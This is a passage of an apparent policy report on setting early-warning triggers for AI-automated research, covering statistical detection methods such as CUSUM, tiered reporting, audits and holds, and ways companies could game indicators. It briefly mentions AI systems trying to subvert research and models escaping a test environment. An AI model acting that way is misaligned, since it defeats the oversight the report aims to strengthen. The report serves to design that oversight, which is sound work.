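Some indicators measure how much faster researchers work, while others measure how much faster AI improves. The two can differ greatly, so a threshold set for one is wrong for the other.

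Suppose that growth in computing power and improvements in software each contribute one unit of AI progress per year. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress must triple, from one unit to three, to double total progress from two units to four.

In Cotra's model, software progress rises with the square root of researchers' labor when only labor speeds up, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labor.

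| Speedup of researchers' labor (illustrative) | Speedup of software progress | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

Confusing the first column with the last could reverse a decision. Suppose a company's researchers accurately report that AI has doubled their output. An official who enters this as an acceleration factor of 2.0 in the running example will put the probability of the fast state at 85% and order a 90-day hold. The correct factor is 1.2, which puts the probability at about 4%. That is just below the break-even probability for a loss ratio of 20, so the evidence favors standing down.

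Someone could just as easily make the opposite mistake, seeing that progress is only 20% faster and concluding that AI is contributing little, even though it has already doubled what the researchers can do.

No fixed conversion would solve the problem, because the right conversion depends on how much labor matters. If software progress rises with labor to the power of 0.5, a ninefold speedup is needed, but the figure would be fivefold at a power of 0.7 and 39-fold at 0.3. It is safer to set the threshold in the same units as the indicator. If that isn't possible, the official should take the whole range of conversions into account when making the decision.

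### When companies can influence the reading

Unlike a river under a flood warning, an AI company may change its behavior in response to a trigger. Berg and Pattillo point out that a successful warning system for currency crises might stop working once it is published, because governments and lenders would act differently. An AI company has more direct influence over the indicator, since it trains the model, often runs the tests and decides when to release the results.

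The test that Anterola and colleagues propose uses release dates when internal dates are not public, and they acknowledge that a company could delay a release to stay below the threshold. Based on their figures, if the threshold were two instead of five, Anthropic could have brought Mythos below it by waiting about six more weeks. The company could have used the model for its own research during that time. Outside auditors with access to unreleased models could prevent this.

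A company's choice of training material can also skew the indicator. *How to game the METR plot*, another forum post, argues that a company could raise its time horizon by training on cybersecurity contests, because most of METR's few tasks lasting two to four hours came from such contests. The author suspects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all the contest tasks because Anthropic had been cautious about teaching it to hack. If so, a sensible safety decision made the model look less capable in general. A company that wanted a low reading could withhold such training on purpose.

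Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how far its predictions are from the real text. Using loss has practical advantages because developers already track it throughout training, it changes smoothly, and, unlike a test, it doesn't run out of hard questions.

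Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 that such limits miss reinforcement learning and that developers could game them. Reinforcement learning is a later stage, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded. It can make a model much better at research without changing its pretraining loss, so a limit on the loss could miss the resulting acceleration. A developer might move effort out of pretraining to stay within the limit. Developers could also influence the loss by choosing the text used to measure it, unless an outsider chooses that text.

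Kaplan works for a company that such limits would bind, but the point about reinforcement learning is a valid reason not to use pretraining loss alone. Used alongside other measures, the loss could still reveal a jump in pretraining efficiency that noisy test scores would hide.

### Stating the error rates as ranges

With no past cases, a single figure for each error rate would claim more than anyone knows. An analyst can still produce a defensible range:

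1. Write down exactly what the indicator measures, including its units, its baseline and the time between readings.
2. Apply the rule to past periods that most people agree were steady, and count the false alarms. A small count proves little. If the rule gave no false alarms in 20 independent quarters, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.
3. Estimate missed warnings by simulation. Assume several kinds of fast state, add realistic noise to the readings, and record how often the trigger stays silent.
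4. Repeat the calculation with the known biases, such as enthusiastic staff, tests that have become too easy and companies that hold results back.
5. Check whether the decision changes anywhere within the range.

The table does this for the running example, with a prior of 0.2 and a loss ratio of 20. The error rates are for the threshold of 1.24, and the last two columns compare that threshold with a more sensitive one of 1.0. Always responding, without an indicator, has an expected loss of 0.8F.

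| Assumption about the indicator (illustrative) | False alarms at 1.24 | Missed warnings at 1.24 | Expected loss at 1.24 | Expected loss at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed so far | 27% | 3% | 0.33F | 0.42F |
| All readings 0.2 too high | 46% | 1% | 0.40F | 0.56F |
| Readings in the fast state 0.3 too low | 27% | 13% | 0.72F | 0.56F |
| Standard deviation of 0.72, as in finance | 37% | 15% | 0.88F | 0.73F |
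| Both of the last two problems | 37% | 26% | 1.34F | 1.06F |

A threshold of 1.24 would therefore produce false alarms in 27% to 46% of steady readings and missed warnings in 1% to 26% of fast ones. The uncertainty about missed warnings matters more, because a missed warning is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

If the indicator is no better than the best ones in finance, a threshold of 1.24 does worse than responding every time. Lowering it to 1.0 raises the loss by 0.09F if the original assumptions are right and reduces it by 0.15F if the indicator is that noisy. An official who doubts the indicator should therefore make this trigger more sensitive, because with this prior and loss ratio, a reading is useful only if it is reliable enough to justify standing down. In the last row, the reading is not reliable enough at either threshold, and the official would do better to ignore it and respond.

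## Repeated readings and the cost of waiting for confirmation

The error rates so far describe a single reading and decision, but a government would read its indicator every month or quarter. Each new reading is another chance to raise a false alarm in the steady state, or to catch an acceleration that earlier readings missed.

In the running example, with a prior of 0.2 and a loss ratio of 20, the threshold of 1.24 gives a false alarm on 27% of steady readings. Over four independent quarterly readings, the chance of at least one false alarm is 72%. If every alarm set off a 90-day hold, companies would be on hold for more than a quarter of the time in the steady state.

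### Asking for two readings in a row

The obvious remedy is to wait for confirmation, so that the trigger fires only after two consecutive readings above 1.24. When progress is steady, a pair of readings then sets it off about 7% of the time (27% of 27%). However, the chance of missing the fast state rises from 3% with one reading to about 6% with two, and the alarm comes three months later. If progress is running at twice its old pace, those three months bring as much progress as six months did before.

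Raising the threshold turns out to be a better remedy.

| Rule (illustrative, quarterly readings) | Average time between false alarms | Average number of readings to an alarm in the fast state |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 1.24 | 3.7 quarters | 1.0 |
| Two in a row above 1.24 | 17 quarters | 2.1 |
| One reading above 1.63 | 17 quarters | 1.2 |
| Three in a row above 1.24 | 67 quarters | 3.2 |
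| One reading above 1.90 | 80 quarters | 1.7 |

Triggering a warning on a single reading above 1.63 gives as few false alarms as waiting for two in a row above 1.24, and it detects the fast state almost a quarter sooner. The confirmation rule discards information because it treats readings of 1.25 and 2.4 the same.

Confirmation protects against blunders. If a test's answers leak into a model's training data, one reading might come out at 3.0 and would trigger any rule that needs only one reading. A second reading from a different test would probably expose the mistake.

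### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method for factory quality control that uses the size of every reading. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, and it has three steps:

1. Turn each reading into a score, which is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. In the running example the score is (reading − 1.5) / 0.16, so readings above 1.5 score positive and readings below it score negative.
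2. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
3. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a fixed height.

Without the reset in the second step, years of steady readings would build up a large negative total, and an acceleration would go unnoticed until it had cancelled that total.

Suppose the alarm height is 4.38 and the fast state begins at the start of the fifth quarter.

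| Quarter (illustrative) | Reading | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −4.38 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | +0.63 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.1 | −2.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | +1.88 | 1.88 |
| 6 | 1.7 | +1.25 | 3.13 |
| 7 | 1.8 | +1.88 | 5.00 (alarm) |

None of the last three readings is remarkable, and a trigger that required one reading above 1.90 would still not have fired. A trigger at 1.24 would have raised false alarms in the first and third quarters.

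The method is most useful when each reading gives little information. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) simulates a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which is too small to see on a chart. CUSUM detects it after 60 readings. An alarm threshold half as high would have caught the shift sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm long before the shift happened.

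### How delay grows with caution

Gary Lorden worked out the terms of this trade in 1971. When false alarms are rare, the average delay is approximately:

delay ≈ ln(permitted time between false alarms) / information per reading

Both times are counted in readings, which here means quarters. The information per reading is the average score that a reading adds in the fast state. For two bell curves of equal width, it is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the squared standard deviation. That is 3.1 in the running example, where the standard deviation is 0.4, and would be 0.78 if the standard deviation were 0.8.

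The logarithm appears because the total behaves differently in the two states. In the fast state, it climbs at a constant average rate, so doubling the alarm height roughly doubles the delay. In the steady state, it keeps falling back to zero, and the probability that random variation carries it to the alarm height shrinks exponentially as that height increases.

| Permitted false alarms (illustrative) | Delay, standard deviation 0.4 | Delay, standard deviation 0.8 | Former progress during the longer delay, at twice the old pace |
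|---|---|---|---|
| One per 20 quarters | 1.0 quarter | 3.8 quarters | 1.9 years |
| One per 80 quarters | 1.4 quarters | 5.6 quarters | 2.8 years |
| One per 320 quarters | 1.8 quarters | 7.4 quarters | 3.7 years |

With the better indicator, reducing false alarms from one in 20 years to one in 80 years delays the warning by less than half a calendar quarter. Doubling the scatter in the readings quadruples the delay. A government that wants earlier warnings should therefore spend money on better measurement before it accepts more false alarms.

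Lorden judged each method by its average delay under the least favorable conditions, and showed that CUSUM comes close to the best possible result as false alarms become rare. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal for independent readings (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025, *Change, dependence, and discovery*). The single-reading rule has the advantage, noted by Xie and colleagues, of giving the highest chance of catching a change immediately, so it would suit a government whose response could help only in the first quarter.

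The formula is less accurate when false alarms are fairly common. At one false alarm per 80 quarters, it gives a detection delay of 1.4 quarters for the less noisy indicator and 5.6 for the noisier one, while a finer calculation gives about 1.6 and 4.1. A trigger based on a single reading, with the same false-alarm rate, would take 1.7 and 6.2 quarters, so CUSUM helps much more when the indicator is noisy.

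### A test on AI benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how quickly benchmark scores could reveal an acceleration. They used the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and simulated a world in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. Their detector fitted a line with one bend and raised an alarm if the slope was sufficiently steeper after the bend than before it.

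With moderate noise, the detector used by Ho and colleagues found a twofold acceleration within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% under some conditions. Noise mattered far more than the size of the acceleration. An eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long, while a fourfold acceleration was only slightly easier to find than a twofold one. Ho and colleagues call the detector ad hoc and suggest borrowing methods from sequential testing, the field that includes CUSUM.

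On real data, the detector found a bend in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast, so a trigger set at exactly a twofold speedup would not have fired.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and linked it to the reasoning models that appeared in 2024. It was published in April 2026, more than 15 months after the end of 2024. The study was retrospective and nobody was running an alarm, so the gap doesn't measure the shortest possible delay, but it does show how long a change can go on before researchers describe the evidence as strong.

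### What one more quarter costs

One false alarm per 80 quarters is an arbitrary allowance. In the 1960s, the Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev instead assigned a fixed penalty to a false alarm and another to every reading taken after the change. Tartakovsky and colleagues explain that the best rule under these penalties is to keep updating the probability that the change has happened and to act when it passes a threshold.

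Suppose the fast state has a 5% chance of beginning in any quarter, or about 19% over a year. For the series in the CUSUM table, the probability of the fast state is 9% after the third quarter and 1% after the fourth. It then rises to 30%, 64% and 93% over the next three quarters.

The right threshold depends on how much the official loses by waiting. In a one-off decision, an official who stays silent in the fast state loses all of M, the avoidable loss. When another reading is coming, the official loses only D, the part of M that can no longer be avoided after one more quarter of delay. If each response lasts a quarter, and the official can renew it and keep taking readings, the break-even probability becomes F / (F + D).

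Suppose the loss ratio is 20 and a quarter's delay makes a tenth of the avoidable loss unavoidable. D is then twice F, the break-even probability is 33%, and the official responds in the sixth quarter. If a quarter's delay makes all of the loss unavoidable, the earlier figure of 4.8% still applies, and the official responds to a false alarm in the third quarter. The case for waiting therefore depends on how fast the chance to prevent the loss disappears. Someone who expects acceleration to compound quickly has good reason to reject a confirmation rule that someone else would find sensible.

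### Readings that share an error

All these figures assume that each reading's error is independent of the last. Real errors often carry over from one reading to the next, because the same company runs the same tests and the same analysts make the same choices.

Confirmation helps much less when the errors in consecutive readings are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the chance that two steady readings both exceed 1.24 is 14%, compared with 7% if the errors are independent. If the errors are identical, the chance is 27%, the same as for a single reading, so the second reading only adds delay.

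METR's 2026 examination of Anthropic illustrates how repeated readings could share an error. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Repeating the analysis every quarter with the same choices would not reduce that uncertainty.

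Engineers know this problem well from factories. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) reports that charts designed for independent readings have led to seriously misleading conclusions when the readings were correlated. One remedy is to move the alarm limits to offset the correlation, as *Optimization design of the CUSUM and EWMA charts for autocorrelated processes* describes. Another is to score only the part of each reading that earlier readings didn't predict. CUSUM then remains close to optimal when false alarms are rare, provided the evidence accumulates at a stable rate. Both remedies require an estimate of the correlation, which is hard to estimate well from a few years of quarterly readings.

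### A baseline that moves

The acceleration factor is a ratio, so a mistake in the baseline affects every reading. In Ho and colleagues' data, progress after the bend was 0.69 units a year. Dividing by the rate before the bend, 0.35, gives a factor of 1.96. Dividing by the average over the whole period, 0.55, gives 1.25. In the running example, with a prior of 0.2, a factor of 1.96 implies an 82% probability of the fast state, while a factor of 1.25 implies 5%.

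CUSUM is especially sensitive to this because it adds up small, persistent differences. Suppose the average reading under steady progress drifts from 1.0 to 1.3, perhaps because companies are buying more chips. A detector tuned for one false alarm in 80 quarters, or 20 years, would then raise one about every three years. If the average settles above 1.5, the total will keep climbing until it triggers an alarm, even if the faster pace is harmless.

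Officials can recognize a drifting baseline because the total rises slowly over many quarters without any large reading. When they see this pattern, they should recalculate the readings with several baselines before ordering anything. A permanent step up in pace with a known cause, such as the reasoning models of 2024, may justify a new baseline. But the government should write down in advance what counts as a reason to reset, so that resets don't hide a gradual acceleration.

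### How often to measure

More frequent readings could shorten the delay, but errors in test scores matter more over shorter intervals. If the scores are equally uncertain each time, measuring over one month instead of three triples the error in the measured rate of progress. In the running example, the standard deviation would rise from 0.4 to 1.2, and the threshold of 1.24 would give a false alarm in 42% of steady months.

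Anthropic's estimates of acceleration for Claude Mythos Preview depended even more on the starting point than those of Anterola and colleagues. According to the forum post *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.86-fold measured from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold measured from Opus 4.6.

Errors of this kind make monthly gains zigzag, because a score that is too high makes one month's gain too large and the next month's too small. Rolling averages have the opposite problem of making consecutive readings too similar, because a 12-month average recalculated every month shares 11 months of data with the previous one. A single unusually high score can therefore keep the reading high for a year. Vanhatalo (2015) lists frequent sampling among the causes of correlated readings, which change both the false-alarm rate and the ability to detect a shift.

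Measuring only when a company releases a model also distorts the results. Epoch AI points out that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and it checked its results by estimating capability for the days between releases. Measuring on a fixed schedule, with access to unreleased models, avoids this problem.

Infrequent readings can delay detection. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. A change that begins just after one report's cutoff could go unreported for about seven months. The policy calls for an extra analysis within 30 days if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but this shortens the delay only if the company notices the change.

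Quarterly readings are a reasonable starting point for test scores. An agency could still collect raw data every month if its scoring method accounts for the overlap.

### Whether acceleration must be "sustained"

Some company thresholds are met only if a faster pace of progress lasts for months. This excludes brief jumps, such as one unusually good model followed by an ordinary one, but wording a trigger this way can make it almost useless.

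Suppose the rule requires three quarterly readings in a row of at least 2.0. In the running example, half of the readings in the fast state fall below 2.0, and one low reading restarts the count. The trigger therefore takes an average of 14 quarters, or three and a half years, to fire after a real acceleration begins. At twice the old pace, that is as much progress as used to take seven years.

Officials can recognize this failure from a series of near misses, such as 2.2, 1.9, 2.3 and 1.8. Those readings average above 2.0, yet the rule never counts two quarters in a row. A better rule defines "sustained" by the average over the period or by a CUSUM total, and sets the threshold below the pace that causes concern. To guard against errors, the rule can cap how much one reading adds to the total, so that at least two readings must contribute to an alarm.

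### Whether to act on forecasts

A trigger based only on observed progress will always fire after the acceleration has begun. Also acting on forecasts, as Anthropic's policy allows, could remove the delay.

Letting a forecast set off the trigger adds a second source of false alarms. Suppose a panel of forecasters wrongly predicts an acceleration in 10% of steady quarters, and observations alone give one false alarm per 80 quarters. A trigger that fires on either a forecast or an observation would then give a false alarm about once every nine quarters. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on how often the forecasts come early and how useful the extra time is.

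Forecasts also leave more room for choice. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to past progress and found that several faster-than-linear ones performed well on any single measure, so it could not determine a precise growth rate. A company that wants to meet the threshold, or avoid it, may be able to find a defensible curve that produces the result it prefers.

A government can limit this by fixing the forecasting method in advance and testing it on old data. Epoch AI ran such a test by fitting each curve to early results and checking its predictions against later ones, mainly over the next six months. Each forecast should also include a probability and a date. If a company predicts a doubling by March and it has not happened by June, the forecast has failed, and officials should trust the next one less. Without a date, a company could keep predicting a doubling indefinitely, or predict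 none until the doubling is already visible.

### Subtracting the reaction time

An alarm is only useful if there is still enough time to act on it, so officials should start from the last moment when a response would help and work backwards.

Suppose that moment comes six quarters after the acceleration begins. The response takes two quarters to work, officials need one quarter to decide and issue orders, and assessing the evidence takes another. That leaves two quarters for detection. By Lorden's formula, the better indicator gives less than one false alarm per century at a two-quarter delay. An indicator with a standard deviation of 0.8 gives one about every five quarters at the same delay, or about every 11 by the finer calculation.

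Allowing three months for the assessment is realistic. Lorica reports that METR's examination of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted still had several plausible interpretations. On the same day, 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's models of 15 July might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. Still, outsiders learned of the possible crossing 16 weeks later, and at twice the old pace, 16 weeks brings as much progress as 32 weeks did before.

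Officials should plan around a detection delay that the detector would exceed only rarely, say one time in ten, rather than the average delay. If they plan around an average delay of two quarters, many accelerations will take longer than that to detect, and the response to those will come too late.

Governments may also underestimate how long they take to act. The Commerce Department ordered restrictions on Anthropic's models three days after their release in June 2026, but it used an existing power. A new power could be delayed by drafting, consultation and lawsuits. A rehearsal with an invented alarm would show how long each step takes. In this example, if the decision took three quarters instead of one, there would be no time left for detection.

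## Cheap early triggers and the value of what they reveal

An official who isn't sure enough to order a hold can ask companies for data or send in auditors instead of waiting for the next reading. These steps are far less disruptive than a hold, and the answers may show whether to order one. How early to take them depends on how much the answers would improve that decision.

### What one reading is worth

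The value of information is how much an observation lowers the expected loss of the decision that follows it. The American engineer Ronald Howard set out the theory in 1966. The upper limit is the value of perfect information, the most an official should pay a source that is always right. Gross compares such a source to a clairvoyant in *Value of Information*. Real indicators are imperfect, so their readings are worth less than this limit.

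In the running example, the prior probability of the fast state is 0.2 and the loss ratio is 20, so if a false alarm is a loss of 1 unit, a missed warning is a loss of 20. Without a reading, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.80 from responding and 0.2 × 20 = 4 from staying silent, so the official responds. With perfect information, the official would respond only in the fast state and lose nothing, so perfect information is worth 0.80.

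With the threshold at 1.24, one reading lowers the expected loss from 0.80 to (0.8 × 27.2%) + (0.2 × 20 × 2.9%) = 0.33. That makes the reading worth about 0.47, or about $2.3 billion if a mistaken hold costs $5 billion. A second independent reading would lower the loss to 0.13, adding only about 0.21.

The value also depends on how likely the fast state already seems.

| Probability of the fast state (illustrative, loss ratio 20) | Best action without a reading | Value of certainty | Value of one reading |
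|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Do nothing | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| 1% | Do nothing | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4.8% | Either | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 20% | Respond | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 50% | Respond | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 90% | Respond | 0.10 | 0.01 |

A reading is most valuable at the break-even probability, where the official has no reason to prefer either action. It has little value when the probability is very low or very high, because it would rarely change the official's decision.

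### Why an audit pays long before a hold does

Suppose an audit costs 0.01 units and is as informative as one reading. For a $5 billion hold, the audit would cost $50 million, about four times the earlier estimate for auditing five companies.

When the probability of the fast state is 0.16%, silence has an expected loss of 0.032. With an audit, the official would order a hold only if the result were above 2.05, which happens in 45% of fast states and 0.4% of steady ones. Holds in those fast states reduce the expected loss by about 0.014, while false alarms add about 0.004. The net reduction of 0.010 just covers the cost of the audit. The audit is therefore worthwhile at probabilities from 0.16% to about 91%, above which the official should order the hold without one. If no audit is available, a hold is better than silence only above 4.8%, which is 30 times the probability at which an audit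 becomes worthwhile.

People who disagree about how bad a missed warning is compared with a false alarm can still agree on the audit. Someone who thinks a missed warning is no worse would order a hold only above a 50% probability, but by the same calculation they would pay for an audit above about 3%.

A data request is even cheaper, at about $1 million or 0.0002 units, but company reports are likely to be noisier than an audit. Suppose their standard deviation is 0.8, compared with 0.4 for an audit, and the probability of the fast state is 0.1%. If the only possible response is a hold, a report would have to show an acceleration factor above 4.0 to justify it, which happens in only 0.6% of fast states. The report is then worth 0.00004 units, about a fifth of its cost.

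The result changes if the official can order an audit after seeing the report. A reading above 1.80 is now enough to justify the audit, and the two steps together catch 37% of fast states in the first quarter. The report is worth 0.004, about 20 times its cost. With an audit available, reporting pays whenever the probability of the fast state is above roughly 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. (This assumes that the report and the audit make independent errors.)

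This is the argument for tiered triggers, a series of thresholds in which the lowest prompts the least burdensome response and the highest prompts the most burdensome. The lower tiers are useful mainly because what the government learns from them helps it decide when to use the next tier.

### A ladder with three tiers

| Tier | Response | Probability of the fast state at which it starts (illustrative) | When it ends |
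|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Leading companies send the government confidential figures every quarter | 0.025% | At a fixed review date, if the figures have not influenced any decision |
| Outside audit | Auditors check the figures, with access to unreleased models and internal records | 0.16% | When the auditors deliver their findings (another audit needs new evidence) |
| Restriction | Companies may not use a new model for research for 90 days | 4.8% | When the probability falls below 4.8%, or after 90 days unless new evidence supports renewal |

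The first two thresholds are so low that most people in the debate already give the fast state a probability above them. Even a skeptic who puts that probability at 1 in 500 should want an audit if they accept the loss ratio of 20. The restriction is the controversial tier because its threshold depends heavily on disputed estimates of the losses a hold would cause and prevent.

Existing proposals contain all three tiers, though seldom with a number attached.

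### What companies would report

The Institute for Progress proposes five criteria for policies that governments could adopt now. Such policies should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
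- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

Reporting does well on all five. The think tank wants companies to share figures such as the gap in ability between their internal and public models, how often people review each type of task that AI does, and how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI instead of by people.

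Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They suggest starting with four of their 14 measures: how far companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, how often AI systems try to subvert the research, how companies divide their computing power, and what share of research spending goes to computing. The first measure is commercially very sensitive because it reveals a company's strategy. Counting researchers would be easier, since companies already keep personnel records, but the count could be misleading. As long as some steps still need people, AI may make those people more valuable, so a company could hire more researchers while automating most of their old work.

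Someone also has to read the reports. In *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024) propose an office in the Commerce Department with 15 staff and a budget of $8 million a year. It would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year on dangerous capabilities, at a cost of $8,000 to $80,000 each, and pass them to the agencies able to respond. Reports on research automation could go through the same office.

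The main disagreement is over whether companies should have to report their figures on automation. The Institute for Progress would keep this reporting voluntary. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require companies to disclose only how they manage the risks, what incidents they have had and how they intend their models to behave. That reduces the burden on companies, but those with alarming figures have the most reason to keep them private, and those figures are the most useful to officials. A legal duty to report the figures confidentially would work better.

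In January 2024 the US government compelled companies to disclose private information about frontier AI development, using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives it emergency powers over industry. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalized it. Two bills from the summer of 2026 would make some reporting mandatory. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. This second requirement is close to a trigger for the fast state, but "materially" would need a numerical threshold.

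### What auditors would see

Auditors can check whether a company's figures are right. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) describes four levels of assurance, from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even against deception. The lowest level would be the baseline for all frontier AI. The paper also calls for access to private information and for audits that cover internal use of models, which is where automated research happens.

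Anthropic (2026) proposed outside evaluation in its June Advanced AI Framework. Companies would have to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Companies would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from picking the most lenient one. Amodei has since called for evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

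Both of Anthropic's proposals make outside checks permanent rather than triggered. The low threshold for audits supports making them permanent. A permanent evaluator also saves time, because nobody has to negotiate access after a worrying report. A government could require basic audits all the time and use the trigger for deeper ones.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a rival proposal from OpenAI for neglecting this groundwork. OpenAI's proposal is far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds and who would assess the risks. Without those details, officials could not tell when to move from one tier to the next.

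### When to restrict

Clymer and colleagues attach different safeguards to two thresholds. AI agents reach the lower one when they do most of a company's research. By then, the company should understand in detail how its models are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents misusing its computing power. Agents reach the higher threshold when they could improve enough within about a year to be able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. That improvement would have to take less than 100 times the computing power of a frontier training run and help from only a handful of people. By then, the company should be quick to tell its government about potentially catastrophic risks from the research and should have secured its models against theft.

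Telling the government takes little effort and is informative, so under tiered triggers it belongs at the lower threshold or below it. The security measures also need an early start, because most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, Clymer and colleagues estimate. They decline to name a metric for the higher threshold, because predicting rapid improvement takes varied evidence that is hard to specify in advance. A threshold stated as a probability avoids this problem, since an official can update the probability estimate with evidence that nobody foresaw.

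METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), a submission on US AI policy, follows an order closer to the ladder in this report. It suggests that the government prepare to require reports and outside oversight for projects above a certain scale, and stronger security for models above a certain capability level.

The Institute for Progress wants the government's AI testing office, CAISI, to draft thresholds for unacceptable risk in automated research, along with "if-then" commitments to act on them. Its examples are the pace of improvement on difficult tests and an AI system finding a practical way to break widely used encryption. If a threshold were crossed, the government would consider moving staff and computing power out of automated research. Officials could still do nothing, but the think tank does not believe the evidence justifies a restriction yet. Planning a 90-day hold would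 meet its third criterion, but imposing one would not.

Parekh reports that Anthropic is voluntarily delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Six weeks is nearly half the length of the hold in the ladder.

### Incidents that should skip a tier

Some events should lead to a response whatever the acceleration factor is. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Applied to ten incidents, the criteria led to escalation for five, an alert to other countries for two and no response for three.

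Gomez and colleagues' criteria call for immediate escalation, before anyone confirms harm, if a model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, if its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leave the company without permission, or if the developer loses control of it. The World Health Organization similarly requires countries to report any case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify acting this early when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the cause and the resulting harm. A fast state in AI research could meet all three conditions.

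Warning triggers in current laws mostly require that harm has already occurred. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The Institute for Progress notes that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models escaped from a test environment in July. In the ladder, an escape like that should lead directly to an audit.

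The test by Gomez and colleagues was small, and other assessors might have classified some incidents differently. It also covered harmful events rather than the pace of research, so it supports adding these shortcuts but is little help in setting the other thresholds.

### When early information is worthless

Information has no value if it can't change what the official does. Suppose an audit gives only a pass or a fail and is right 80% of the time in either state. If the probability of the fast state starts at 20%, a fail raises it to 50% and a pass lowers it to 5.9%. Both are above the 4.8% threshold, so the official orders the hold either way. If the probability starts at 1%, even a fail raises it only to 3.9%, so the official does nothing either way. This audit can change the decision only when the starting probability is between about 1.2% and 17%. Auditors should report their measurements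 as well as a verdict, because an extreme measurement can change a decision that a pass or fail alone could not.

The same problem arises if the government has no legal power to act. An audit that reveals a fast state is then useful only if companies respond by stopping voluntarily or legislators respond by passing a law in time. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that governments may need new powers to intervene quickly.

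Information can also arrive too late. Suppose the probability is 20%, an audit takes three months, and a tenth of the avoidable loss becomes unavoidable during that time. Waiting for the audit adds an expected loss of 0.40, and the errors that remain after it add 0.32. The total of 0.72 is only slightly lower than the expected loss of 0.80 from ordering a hold immediately. If more than about 12% of the avoidable loss becomes unavoidable during the audit, the official should order the hold first and audit while it is in force.

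Finally, a company may withhold the information, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. Gomez and colleagues point out that usually only developers can see the early signs of an incident, and that they have the least incentive to report them. But withholding the information is also evidence. Suppose companies leave a figure blank 10% of the time in the steady state, for ordinary commercial reasons, and 50% of the time in the fast state. A blank is then five times as likely in the fast state, so it raises the probability of that state from 0.1% to about 0.5%, enough to justify an audit. If the government announces in advance that a missing figure will lead to an audit, companies also have less to gain from leaving it out.

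### Would officials stop paying attention?

More triggers mean more alarms, and officials might learn to ignore them. In the running example, with a prior of 0.1% each quarter, steady progress would set off an audit in 16% of quarters, or about once every year and a half. It would lead to a mistaken hold in only about 0.17% of quarters, or once in about 150 years. Nearly all the false alarms would happen at the audit stage, where the loss from each is 0.01 instead of 1. The government can also treat audits as routine, so that false alarms do less to make officials ignore later warnings.

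An alarm that never switches off is a more serious problem. Gomez and colleagues found that their criteria were permanently met when harm was continuous and spread across many countries, which would make escalation meaningless. A trigger that fired whenever a company used AI for research would have the same fault. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise an alarm only when losses exceed a set tolerance. The acceleration factor similarly compares progress with a baseline, which needs enough past data to be reliable.

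### Would each step make the next one automatic?

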